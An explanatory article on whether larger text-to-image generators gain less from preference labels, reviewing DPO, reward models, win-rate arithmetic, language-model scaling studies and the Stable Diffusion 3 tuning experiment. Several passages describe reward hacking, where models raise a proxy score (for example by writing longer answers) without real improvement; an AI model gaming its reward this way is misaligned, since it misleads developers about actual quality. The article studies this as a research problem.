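# Do larger text-to-image models gain less from preference labels, and how could this be tested?

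## How image generators learn from preferences, and what diminishing returns would mean

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Developers usually train the network on a very large collection of captioned images, then tune it on preference labels. Each label records which of two images made from the same prompt is better, and comes from either a person (a human label) or another AI model (an AI label). *SPROUT* (2026), a paper on making this second stage, preference tuning, more efficient, calls it a standard approach.

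Labels cost money and large generators are expensive to tune, so it matters whether the largest generators gain less from preference tuning than smaller ones do. By October 2026, nobody had published a controlled test. One difficulty is that "gain less" has several meanings, and an experiment can support one without testing the others. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of how the tuning works.

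### From noise to an image

Most current image generators are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow models. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a fixed process that gradually turns real images into noise, and a network that learns to reverse it. Once trained, the network can turn fresh noise into a new image. In a flow model, the network predicts a velocity, which is the direction and speed to move at each point between noise and image.

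In *Abra*, for example, Chickering, Lin and colleagues (2026) compress each training image into a small grid of numbers and mix that grid with random noise in varying proportions. The network receives the mixture and a numerical encoding of the caption, and learns to predict the velocity along the straight line between the clean image and the noise. To make a picture, they start from pure noise, take 50 small steps in the predicted directions, and use a decoder to turn the result into pixels. They hide the caption a tenth of the time during training, so the network can predict both with and without a prompt. A setting called guidance controls how much the sampler exaggerates the difference between those two predictions. High guidance generally makes images follow the prompt more closely, while low guidance keeps them closer to the training images.

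Pretraining teaches the network what captioned pictures look like, including their objects, styles and lighting, and which words go with them. It doesn't specifically train the network to produce the pictures people would choose, because the objective rewards resemblance to the training data, and a large web collection contains plenty of dull or badly composed images. Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024) note in *Alignment of Diffusion Models* that pretrained generators can produce technically plausible images that miss an artistic nuance or part of a complicated prompt. Preference tuning starts from the pretrained generator, called the base model, and tries to correct these shortcomings.

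### Two routes from labels to a better generator

One method trains a reward model, a second network that scores an image for a given prompt. Developers fit it to preference labels so that the winner of each pair scores above the loser. They usually relate scores to votes with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that image A beats image B is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is A's score minus B's. The generator then produces images, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring images more likely. GRPO, a popular algorithm for this, compares several images from the same prompt with each other. A penalty on KL distance, which measures how far the generator's output distribution has moved from the base model's, limits that movement. This method needs fresh images at every update, which takes a lot of compute. It also optimises a stand-in for human taste, so the score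 can rise without people liking the images more, a failure known as reward hacking.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the separate reward model. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the base model and adjusts the generator until the winner of each pair is more probable, relative to the frozen copy, than the loser. Lai and colleagues show that this works because the ratio between the tuned and frozen models' probabilities acts as a reward, so DPO pursues the same goal as the reward-model route in one supervised step. (Diffusion models need an approximation, because computing the exact probability of a finished image takes a lot of computation.) DPO can run on a fixed set of old pairs without new images, but those pairs often come from other generators, so the same number of labels may not be equally useful to every generator. In an on-policy pair, by contrast, both images come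 from the generator being tuned. *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs* (2025) warns that labels collected for one generator, such as Stable Diffusion 1.5, may no longer work for a successor such as Stable Diffusion 3.0.

### Win rate and preference gain

The natural way to measure the effect of tuning is to show judges two images for the same prompt, one from the tuned generator and one from its own base model. The win rate, w, is the share of comparisons the tuned generator wins. At 50%, tuning has made no difference that the judges can see.

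The preference gain, ln(w/(1−w)), is a better unit than percentage points for comparing generators of different sizes. It is the win rate w on the log-odds scale, and if the Bradley–Terry formula holds, it equals the gap between two scores. Suppose a small generator wins 70% of comparisons with its base model and a large one wins 60% against its own. The odds are 0.70/0.30 = 2.33 and 0.60/0.40 = 1.5, so the preference gains are ln 2.33 = 0.85 and ln 1.5 = 0.41. The small generator therefore gained about twice as much. Percentage points understate gains near 100%. Going from 90% to 95% adds more preference gain (0.75) than going from 50% to 60% (0.41).

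Public voting arenas use Elo ratings, in which the difference between two models' ratings is the log-odds that one beats the other, expressed in different units. *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised Qwen-Image-2.0's arena rating from 1115 to 1193. That 78-point difference implies a win rate of about 61% over the version without reinforcement learning, a gain of 0.45 in log-odds.

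Preference gain measures improvement over the generator's own starting point, so a small generator with a gain of 0.85 may still make worse pictures than a large untuned one. Pooling over prompts also hides variation between them. If tuning changes nothing on half the prompts and the tuned generator wins 90% of the time on the rest, the pooled win rate is 70% and the gain is 0.85, although the average of the two separate gains is 1.10.

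Many papers report reward-model scores instead of votes, which is cheaper but riskier. Ma and colleagues collect two results for DanceGRPO, a version of GRPO for image and video models. Tuning raised the older Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 0.239 to 0.365 on the reward model HPS-v2.1, and the newer FLUX.1-dev from 0.304 to 0.343. The stronger generator gained less on this score, but the older one also finished ahead of it, and its tuning run was set up to raise that same score. Stable Diffusion 1.4 may really have overtaken FLUX, but it seems likelier that part of the rise in its score was reward hacking.

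A win rate w estimated from n independent votes also has a standard error of sqrt(w(1−w)/n). With 500 votes and a win rate of 60%, this is 2.2 percentage points, or about 0.09 in preference gain.

The formula assumes that votes are independent, but people voting on the same prompt usually look at the same two images. If one image shows a hand with six fingers, everyone sees it, and their votes tend to agree. Each extra vote on a prompt therefore adds less information than a vote on a new prompt would. *When Preference Labels Fall Short* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a user study with 18 participants and 60 prompts, which would make 1,080 votes if every participant judged every prompt. For a win rate of 60%, the formula would then give a standard error of 1.5 points if all the votes were independent, and 6.3 points if the participants always agreed with each other, since only the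 60 prompts would count. The actual standard error lies between these two figures. One person's votes on different prompts are also related, because they reflect the same tastes.

### Returns in size, in labels and over a training run

If returns diminish with size, a larger generator shows a smaller preference gain from the same number and quality of labels. If returns diminish with labels, each further label improves a given generator less than the one before. Both differ from reward leveling off during a single training run.

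Some invented preference gains show how these come apart:

| | Small generator, 10,000 labels | Small generator, 20,000 labels | Large generator, 10,000 labels | Large generator, 20,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns in size only | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Diminishing returns in labels only | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Neither | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

In the top row, the large generator gains half as much as the small one, but for both generators the second 10,000 labels add as much as the first. In the middle row, the second batch adds a third as much as the first, and generator size makes no difference. The bottom row could hold even if the reward stopped rising long before the end of all four runs. A developer who stops each run while the reward is still rising could get the results in either of the top two rows without seeing the reward level off.

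A training run can plateau because of its KL penalty rather than its labels or model size. Lai and colleagues give the best generator possible under this penalty, which is the base distribution multiplied by exp(score/β) and rescaled to sum to one, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Once the generator gets close to that distribution, further training brings no improvement, however many labels went into the reward model. A weaker penalty would raise the plateau but make reward hacking more likely.

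Experiments tend to isolate one of these effects at a time. Chen and colleagues varied the number of pairs for a single generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5. Going from 256 pairs to 512 improved most scores, and adding more brought little further improvement. This is diminishing returns in labels, or something close to it, since they made the pairs from professional photographs and deliberately damaged copies instead of collecting votes. Because they tested only one generator, the result can't show whether model size matters. *Efficient 3D Content Reconstruction and Generation* (2026) separates data from computation. When reinforcement learning tuned a diffusion model to produce consistent views of an object, reward rose smoothly with compute, but adding prompts beyond an optimal number lowered it. Prompts aren't preference labels, so the parallel is loose, but the result shows that a curve against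 one resource can't substitute for a curve against another.

### Two predictions, and what "large" means

There are two rival predictions about how model size affects the gain from preference labels. One is that a better base model gains less, because labels have little to correct if people already like its images. *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (2026) gives a small example from the task of rendering words in images, where a correctly spelled word leaves nothing to fix. Tuned generators scored higher than their base model, but their lead shrank as the base model generated more samples and scores neared the maximum.

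The other prediction is that a larger model learns more from each label. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) tuned language models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics problems and found that larger ones learned more from the same data. The advantage levelled off beyond 32 billion, but this does not mean that larger models gained less, since the largest still learned the most, by a smaller margin. However, the models were rewarded for correct answers, not for matching people's preferences. Both mechanisms could also operate at once in image generators, and larger models might then gain more from labels in some size ranges and less in others.

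"Large" can refer to the number of parameters, the computation spent on pretraining, or the quality of the base model. The prediction that larger models have less left to gain is about quality, while the prediction that they learn more per label is presumably about parameters. Chickering and colleagues varied parameters and training data separately in one family of generators, from 60 million to 2 billion parameters, and found that extra data can largely make up for fewer parameters. At a fixed compute budget, doubling the training data per parameter beyond the optimum raised the loss by less than 0.5%. By rough arithmetic, that means a generator with about 30% fewer parameters had almost the same loss. Giving a big model too little data did serious damage. The best way to divide compute also depended on how quality was measured. As budgets grew, measures of resemblance to real images, such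 as FID, were best when more of the compute went into data, while CLIPScore, which measures fit to the prompt, was best when more went into parameters.

Chen and colleagues supply a good example of how these difficulties combine. They report DPO results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the same 851,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic, a public collection of human votes. They also tuned both generators with their own method on 512 of the photograph pairs. The rises in four reward models' scores, on a shared set of test prompts, were as follows:

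| Reward model | Pick-a-Pic, SD 1.5 | Pick-a-Pic, SD 3.5 Medium | Photographs, SD 1.5 | Photographs, SD 3.5 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| ImageReward | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| UnifiedReward | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| HPSv3 | 0.79 | 0.44 | 1.37 | 1.69 |

When trained on the public votes, the larger generator gained less or the same on every measure. When trained on the photographs, it gained more on two measures, the same on one and less on one. Neither half of the table shows whether size affects the gain, because the generators also differ in design and training, the second method adds a warm-up stage that plain DPO lacks, and reward-model points are not votes. But Chen and colleagues point out that the quality of the generators used to make image pairs limits what a model can learn from them. The Pick-a-Pic images predate Stable Diffusion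 3.5, and even the winners often contain visible faults, while the newer generator can still learn from a good photograph. Its smaller gain on the public votes may therefore have come from the labels rather than its size.

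## Language models: how gains from feedback change with model size

The researchers who deliberately varied model size worked with language models, or with small models of similar design. Preference tuning works much the same way for chatbots as for image generators, with written answers in place of pictures. In two experiments, larger policies (the models being tuned) gained less from a fixed reward model. In most later experiments, larger policies learned faster or reached a higher final performance, but many of these experiments rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems or chess puzzles rather than answers people preferred.

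### A reward model that stands in for people

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how well a policy satisfies people's real preferences as it is trained harder to maximize a reward model's score. Measuring this at many points would take too many human votes, so they used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's early work on training language models to follow instructions.

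The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. Gao and colleagues set aside a tenth of the pairs for validation and used the rest to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against a proxy while tracking the gold score. Reward hacking, which they call overoptimization, occurs when the proxy score keeps rising after the gold score has started to fall.

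They optimised with reinforcement learning, without a KL penalty in most runs, and with best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers from the unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With a proxy of 12 million parameters, the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000 draws, the gold score was back up to 0.55. Scores on single prompts are erratic, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves.

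Gao and colleagues fitted these curves with d, the square root of the KL distance from the starting policy. R is the rise in gold score:

- For best-of-N sampling, R = d(α − βd).
- For reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β ln d).

Here α sets how fast the gain grows, and β sets how fast overoptimization reduces it. Setting the slope to zero shows that the best-of-N gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). The reinforcement learning gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-N gain peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 and falls to zero at d = 5.

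The KL distance of best-of-N sampling is ln N − (N−1)/N, which is 5.9 for 1,000 draws and 10.0 for 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose their formula for best-of-N reward using data up to 1,000 draws, then tested it successfully at 60,000. The precise shape of the curve may still change, because *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) found that a square-root-logarithmic curve fitted better than linear or square-root growth. It used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters, but sampled answers from a single 4-billion-parameter policy, so it did not test the effect of policy size.

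Gao and colleagues briefly tested policy size by comparing policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, each optimized against a 12-million-parameter proxy. They got similar results with a 3-billion-parameter proxy. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less before its peak. Both policies peaked at almost the same KL distance, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same, although Gao and colleagues had expected the larger policy to exploit the proxy sooner. If the formulas hold for both policies, a peak at the same KL distance means the same ratio of α to β, and a smaller gain at the peak means both are smaller. The larger policy's gain curve is then a scaled-down copy of the smaller one's.

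Of these text experiments, this one is the closest to the question about images. When a reward model is trained on preferences, the difference between two scores is roughly the log-odds that one output is preferred to the other. Apart from a rescaling, the rise in gold score is therefore close to a preference gain with the gold model as the judge. Both policies used the same reward model. But two sizes are too few to distinguish a trend from a peculiarity of one model, and Gao and colleagues list policy size as a topic for further study. They also warn that reward models may share mistakes, in which case the gold score would miss some of the damage that people would notice.

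*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) complicates the finding about when policies peak. It tuned policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters against a fixed language-model judge. When the judge gave only its verdict, larger policies reached higher Elo ratings on the gold scale. When the judge reasoned first, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked highest but also declined earliest. It peaked at around step 130, the 4-billion-parameter policy at around step 320, and the two smallest near the end of the recorded run.

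These ratings measure each policy's level, not its gain, so a large policy may rank highest simply because it started highest. The result also doesn't directly contradict Gao and colleagues, because it tracks training steps rather than KL distance (although their larger policy had moved a shorter KL distance than the smaller one after the same number of steps). Stopping every run at step 320 would leave the largest policy well past its peak and the smallest still improving. Gains could then appear to shrink with size even if the largest policy had the biggest gain at its peak.

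### From 9 billion to 200 billion parameters

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) tested a much wider range of model sizes in *Does RLHF Scale?*, with policies of 9 billion, about 32 billion and about 200 billion parameters. They used the same reward model and training method for every policy. The reward model was trained on both preferences and whether answers to reasoning problems were correct.

With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, tuning raised the smallest policy's average score on three reasoning benchmarks by 4.4 percentage points and the largest policy's by 1.9. The gain shrank with each increase in policy size. It also shrank as policy size increased when the reward model had 200 billion parameters, so the decline isn't solely due to the reward model being much smaller than the policy.

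Hou and colleagues compare policy sizes only by that average, but they also give results by task for the 9-billion-parameter policy. With four sampled answers per prompt, its score rose from 48.2 to 53.5 on MATH (competition mathematics), from 27.8 to 32.6 on GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and from 21.0 to 24.3 on LiveCodeBench (programming). It gained only 1.2 points on GSM8K (school mathematics), where it already scored 85.3, and lost a point on MMLU (a broad test of knowledge).

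The larger policy very probably gained less on the log-odds scale too, so the drop from 4.4 to 1.9 doesn't seem to come from measuring in percentage points. The small policy's rise of 4.4 points from an average of 32.3% is about 0.19 in log-odds. To match that with a rise of 1.9 points, the large policy would need to have averaged about 88% before tuning, which is implausibly high for these three benchmarks in 2024.

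But it gained less in correctness, which isn't the same as preference. AlignBench, a test of general chat quality, comes closer to preference, but Hou and colleagues used it to compare reward models and sampling settings and don't report how gains on it vary with policy size. Results on the two kinds of test can differ. The 32-billion-parameter reward model produced better policies than the 9-billion-parameter one on the reasoning tasks, but the smaller reward model had a clear advantage on AlignBench. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger one may have fitted noise in the preference data.

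*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found the opposite on chat. It compared reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, and the largest gave the best scores on ArenaHard, a chat benchmark. The 7-billion-parameter reward model raised scores largely by making answers longer. A result about policy size found with one reward model may therefore not hold with another.

Hou and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to errors in the reward model or to the training method. One of their results fits the second explanation. Using the reward model to pick the best of several answers improved reasoning scores far more than training on the same number of answers per prompt. The policy could already produce better answers, and the reward model often ranked them highest, but training achieved only part of that improvement.

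### When the answer can be checked

Reward-model errors disappear as an explanation if the reward comes from checking an answer. Tan and colleagues, who found that larger language models learn more from the same mathematics problems, describe the relationship with two formulas. The logarithm of the error rate falls in a straight line as the logarithm of the number of problems rises, with slope k. This slope, which they call learning efficiency, depends on the number of parameters N:

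k(N) = K/(1 + N₀/N)

K is the limit that k approaches as models grow very large, and N₀ is the model size at which k reaches half that limit. In one fit for the Qwen2.5 base models, K was 0.135 and N₀ was 11.5 billion parameters. Doubling the number of problems multiplies the error rate by 2^−k, which gives the third column below. The last column uses a different formula, from an appendix to Tan and colleagues' paper, which estimates the most that tuning could ever reduce each model's error rate.

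| Parameters | Learning efficiency, k | Share of errors removed by doubling the problems | Estimated maximum fall in error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 0.028 | 1.9% | 7 points |
| 7 billion | 0.051 | 3.5% | 19 points |
| 14 billion | 0.074 | 5.0% | 25 points |
| 32 billion | 0.099 | 6.7% | 33 points |
| 72 billion | 0.116 | 7.8% | 31 points |

The estimated maximum gain rises steeply up to 32 billion parameters and then dips slightly. The dip may not be meaningful, since the estimates use only the first 30% of each training run. But the gain clearly rises between 7 and 32 billion parameters, whereas Hou and colleagues found the opposite between 9 and 32 billion.

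Reusing checkable problems also works better than reusing preference labels. Tan and colleagues could repeat a smaller set of problems up to 25 times without noticeably worse results than with fresh ones. When Gao and colleagues made four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons, the gold score didn't improve, whereas using four times as many comparisons helped substantially. A likely reason is that a policy learns something from each new attempt at an old problem, while a preference label records only one judgment about one pair of answers. The gains from adding labels may therefore diminish quite differently from the gains from adding checkable problems.

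Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked at how far training can go. They fitted the share of mathematics problems solved after an amount of compute C with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, M is the compute at which the policy has made half its eventual gain, and B is the steepness of the rise. The paper compares a model of 8 billion parameters with Llama 4 Scout, which has 16 groups of parameters called experts and uses about 17 billion parameters for each token. Scout had a much higher ceiling and passed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

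The gain is A − R₀, the ceiling minus the starting point, so a model with a higher ceiling may not gain more, because a stronger model usually starts higher too. The two models also differ in architecture and pretraining. The ceiling also depends on the training recipe. Khatri and colleagues raised the fitted ceiling of the same 8-billion-parameter model from 0.52 to 0.61 by computing the final layer at higher numerical precision. That increase is well beyond the margin of about 0.02 that they estimated from repeated runs of their final method. A recipe that suits one size better than another could easily produce a difference that looks like an effect of size.

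In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided some of these confounds by pretraining their own models. They used chess, where experiments need little compute and a program can check every move. They ran reinforcement learning on models of 20 to 680 million parameters, starting from several points in each model's pretraining. The reward was 1 for a fully correct puzzle solution and 0 otherwise.

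They could not use the S-shaped curve for most models. Its ceiling only becomes visible once a run levels off, and most of their runs stopped long before that, so many different ceilings would have fitted the same points. They fitted a straight line instead:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀)

Here L is the error measure from pretraining, T the amount of pretraining data, C the compute spent on reinforcement learning and C₀ a fixed reference amount. The first term gives the score at the reference amount, and g gives the points gained each time compute goes up tenfold. The slope g rose mainly with pretraining data and more weakly with parameters. It also rose with pretraining data in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics, although that test held size constant. The amount of pretraining data may thus affect the speed of learning more than the number of parameters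 does.

Shen and colleagues fitted this law on puzzles of intermediate difficulty. On easy puzzles, the slopes of the stronger models shrank because those models were approaching the top score. The experiment therefore supported both rival predictions about size, since better-trained models learned faster when they had a lot of room to improve and gained less when they had little.

That could reconcile the results of Tan and colleagues with those of Hou and colleagues. Tan and colleagues used problems hard enough that even the tuned 72-billion-parameter base model solved only about 61% of the held-out set, which left room to improve. But room to improve can't be the whole explanation, since GPQA and LiveCodeBench also left plenty, at least for the 9-billion-parameter policy. The other obvious difference between the two studies is the learned reward model. A clean test would tune the same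 policies on the same problems twice, once with a reward model and once with an answer key, but neither study did this.

### What carries over to images

The results of experiments with checked answers depend most on their subject, and most image prompts have no answer that can be checked. The results on mathematics may be a fair guide for the exceptions, such as whether a sign in the picture is spelled correctly or whether the picture shows four dogs when the prompt asked for four. They are little help in predicting whether people will find a picture more attractive.

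Some ways of fooling a reward model are also specific to text. A chatbot can get higher scores from a weak reward model by writing longer answers, as in *Nemotron-Cascade*, but an image of fixed size can't get longer. Image reward models have their own weaknesses, and the text results don't show whether large generators would exploit them faster. The fitted values of α and β don't carry over to images either, partly because the KL distance of a tuned diffusion model usually has to be approximated. The best-of-N formula for KL distance still applies, because it depends only on ranking N samples, whether they are text or images.

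Win rate is probably a good unit for measuring gains in both language models and text-to-image models. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) found that Elo ratings calculated from pairwise wins in two computer games could be extrapolated to much larger training runs, while average reward could not (*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*).

The argument that carries over best to text-to-image models requires only a fixed judge that makes mistakes. Suppose the judge's score is true quality plus random error, and the two are independent and normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that a fraction V/(V + E) of any rise in the score is then an improvement in true quality, where V is the variance of true quality among the outputs and E is the variance of the judge's error. If V and E are equal, half of the rise is real.

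Now suppose that a larger generator's outputs are more consistently good, so that V is 0.75 while E is still 1. Picking the highest-scoring of N outputs then yields about 20% less real improvement than before, while the gap between the score's rise and the real improvement grows by only about 7%. This looks much like what Gao and colleagues saw in their larger policy, which gained less but overoptimized by nearly the same amount. The calculation isn't specific to text, but it assumes that larger generators vary less in quality from one image to the next, and they could instead vary more.

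Random error can't explain why the gold score eventually falls, because under this model part of every rise in the proxy score reflects a real improvement. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to the proxy scoring outputs unlike those it was trained on. This problem could be worse for images if a new, large generator makes pictures unlike those in an older collection of votes. In their experiments, the larger policy didn't overoptimize more than the smaller one, but overoptimization may depend on how much a model's outputs differ from the reward model's training data.

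The argument is weaker when developers collect fresh labels, because the judge is then no longer fixed. Gao and colleagues consider splitting the tuning into k equal stages and training a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same across stages and the stage distances add up to d, the final gold score would rise by an extra βd ln k. The case for smaller gains in larger generators is therefore strongest for a frozen reward model or an old archive of votes, and weaker when people keep judging the generator's latest images. Even with fresh labels, the larger generator might still gain less. If β is smaller for larger policies, as the two policy sizes in the study suggest, the same formula gives them a smaller benefit from fresh labels. Gao and colleagues left repeated rounds of labelling to future work.

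## Human labels on a 2-billion and an 8-billion-parameter generator

The closest thing to a test of size in image generators is a 2024 experiment in which Stability AI tuned a 2-billion and an 8-billion-parameter model from one family with Diffusion-DPO. People preferred the tuned version of each model to its base version. The experiment can't show which model gained more, largely because of the training method and the images that people voted on.

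### From a vote to a denoising error

Wallace, Dang and colleagues introduced Diffusion-DPO in 2023, in *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization*. Kang, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, set out the derivation. It starts from the best generator possible under a KL penalty, whose distribution is the base model's multiplied by exp(score/β) and rescaled. Solving for the score of an image x gives:

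score(x) = β ln[p(x)/p_base(x)] + β ln Z

Z is the rescaling constant for the prompt. Both images in a pair come from the same prompt, so Z cancels out of the difference between their scores. Putting that difference into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the DPO loss for a winner w and a loser l:

loss = −ln σ(β ln[p(w)/p_base(w)] − β ln[p(l)/p_base(l)])

Here σ(z) is that formula, 1/(1 + e^−z).

A language model can compute p(w) directly, but for a diffusion model p(w) is the sum of the probabilities of every sequence of less and less noisy images that could have ended in the winner. Diffusion-DPO therefore uses the probability of a whole sequence, averaged over the sequences that lead to the image. This average is inside −ln σ, a convex function, so by Jensen's inequality moving it outside cannot lower the loss. Training then minimises this upper bound on the original loss, which can be estimated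 from a single randomly chosen step. The developer gets the noisy image for that step by adding random noise to the labelled image, as in pretraining, which approximates running the generator.

At a single step the generator's prediction is a normal distribution, and its log-probability falls with the squared error. The log-ratios therefore become differences in squared error. Let D_w be the tuned generator's error in predicting the noise in the winner, minus the frozen copy's error on the same noisy image, and let D_l be the same quantity for the loser. The loss is then:

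loss = ln(1 + exp(k(D_w − D_l)))

The constant k combines β, the number of steps and a weight for the noise level. Before training, the generator and its frozen copy are identical, so both differences are zero and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. When k(D_w − D_l) reaches −1, the loss is 0.31.

The loss depends only on the difference between D_w and D_l, so it can fall while the generator gets worse at reconstructing the winner, provided that it gets worse at reconstructing the loser even faster. *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) shows that as ordinary Diffusion-DPO training went on, the error on winners and the gap between winners and losers both kept growing, and the images drifted towards oversaturated colours and distortion. Doubling the length of a run may therefore do harm as well as good.

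### The same votes, two older generators

Most researchers who use this method train on Pick-a-Pic. Without ties, it has 851,000 pairs from only 58,960 prompts, according to *ToPO* (2026). That is about 14 pairs per prompt, so the dataset is less varied than its size suggests.

Researchers have often tuned both Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger, newer Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) on these votes. *ToPO* reports that Diffusion-DPO raised PickScore by about 0.40 for both models, from 20.54 to 20.95 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 21.87 to 22.26 for SDXL. PickScore is itself a reward model trained on Pick-a-Pic votes. On ImageReward, another reward model, Stable Diffusion 1.5 rose by 0.18 and SDXL by 0.19.

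Two other papers report win rates against the base model, with automatic scores as judges. Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, tested publicly released Diffusion-DPO versions of both generators. Kang and colleagues tested their own variant of the method, which periodically replaces the frozen copy with the current generator, up to a limit on how far the copy may drift. Both papers used test prompts from Pick-a-Pic. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won by the tuned generator:

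| Judge | Diffusion-DPO, SD 1.5 | Diffusion-DPO, SDXL | Kang and colleagues' variant, SD 1.5 | Kang and colleagues' variant, SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 76.4 | 71.7 | 90.0 | 81.2 |
| HPSv2 | 67.7 | 77.6 | 83.8 | 81.8 |
| ImageReward | 60.6 | 65.8 | 77.8 | 71.0 |
| CLIP score | 55.9 | 61.6 | 64.6 | 57.6 |
| Aesthetic score | 65.1 | 53.3 | 78.0 | 59.3 |
| Average | 65.1 | 66.0 | 78.8 | 70.2 |

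With plain Diffusion-DPO, the two generators gained about the same on average, although the judges disagreed about which gained more. On the log-odds scale, the average gains correspond to 0.62 for the smaller generator and 0.66 for the larger. With the variant, the larger generator gained less according to every judge, and the averages correspond to 1.31 for the smaller and 0.86 for the larger. All four cases used votes from the same collection, so whether returns appear to diminish with size depends here on the training method.

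The result may also depend on the settings. Kang and colleagues capped the drift of the frozen copy at 0.005 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.002 for SDXL. They chose both values by experiment. The larger generator was therefore allowed to move less far from its starting point, at least by their approximate measure of KL distance. The two generators differ in generation and design as well as size.

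Automatic judges also cannot establish which method gains more from the human votes. Jiang and colleagues' averages over all their judges and prompts favour Diffusion-DPO (65.2%) over another method, MaPO (60.8%), for tuning SDXL. But *Margin-aware Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models without Reference* (Hong, Paul and colleagues, 2024), which introduced MaPO, reports the opposite order on Imgsys, a public leaderboard, where its MaPO version of SDXL ranked 7th and the Diffusion-DPO version ranked 20th.

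### The Stable Diffusion 3 experiment

Comparing models within one family removes the differences in design. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3, describes a series of flow models whose size depends only on depth, the number of processing blocks. The width of every block is 64 times the depth. The 2-billion-parameter model has 24 blocks and the 8-billion-parameter model has 38.

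Esser and colleagues applied Diffusion-DPO to both models using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and adds a correction to each weight matrix. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices, whose width, called the rank, was 128. The smaller model trained for 4,000 steps and the larger one for 2,000. People then compared each tuned model with its base model on 128 captions from PartiPrompts, a standard set of 1,632 test prompts, with roughly three voters per caption.

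The voters preferred the tuned models at both sizes, for general quality and for following the prompt. Esser and colleagues give the win rates only in a chart. They ran the study to check that their models responded to preference tuning at all, and they draw no conclusion about size.

The 8-billion-parameter model was also tested on GenEval, which automatically checks whether images contain the right objects in the right number, colour and position. Tuning raised its overall score from 0.68 to 0.71 at the same resolution. Counting improved from 0.66 to 0.73 and colours from 0.74 to 0.83, but relative position fell from 0.40 to 0.34. So even the largest model in the family gained from tuning, and some of the gain was in accuracy, not just looks. There is no GenEval result for a tuned 2-billion-parameter model for comparison.

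### Why the pair doesn't settle the question

The most obvious obstacle to comparing the two models is that the smaller one trained for twice as many steps. If both runs used the same batch size, which the paper doesn't give, it also saw twice as many pairs. A smaller gain for the larger model could then be due to its shorter run. But the shorter run could also have spared it some of the damage that *Diffusion-SDPO* describes. Esser and colleagues don't say why they stopped the runs when they did.

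Using the same LoRA rank for both models also gave the larger one fewer trainable parameters relative to its size. For a square weight matrix of width d, which has d² parameters, a rank-128 correction has 256d. That is about 17% of the original number at the smaller model's width of 1,536 and 11% at the larger model's width of 2,432. In total, the larger model had about 2.5 times as many trainable parameters but four times as many frozen ones. It is unclear whether this held the larger model back, since LoRA often works well at much lower ranks.

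Esser and colleagues don't name the preference data in their account of the experiment or say how many pairs they used. They also didn't vary the number, and a single run at each model size can't show whether twice as many labels would have helped the larger model more than the smaller one. A developer deciding how many labels to buy would want to know that.

The small number of captions also makes the win rate imprecise. With 128 independent prompts, a win rate of 60% has a standard error of sqrt(0.6 × 0.4/128), or 4.3 percentage points. The 95% interval is about 8.5 points either way, from 51.5% to 68.5%. This corresponds to a preference gain between 0.06 and 0.78, so the data would be compatible with almost no improvement or with a large one. Three voters per caption would narrow the interval to about 5 points either way if they judged independently, but voters looking at the same two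 images tend to agree.

Comparing the two models is harder still, because both win rates are uncertain. If their errors are independent, the 95% interval for the difference is about 12 points either way. Win rates of 68% for the smaller model and 58% for the larger one could therefore differ by chance, and wouldn't establish that the larger model gains less. Using the same captions for both models could reduce this uncertainty somewhat, if some captions are easier to improve on at both sizes.

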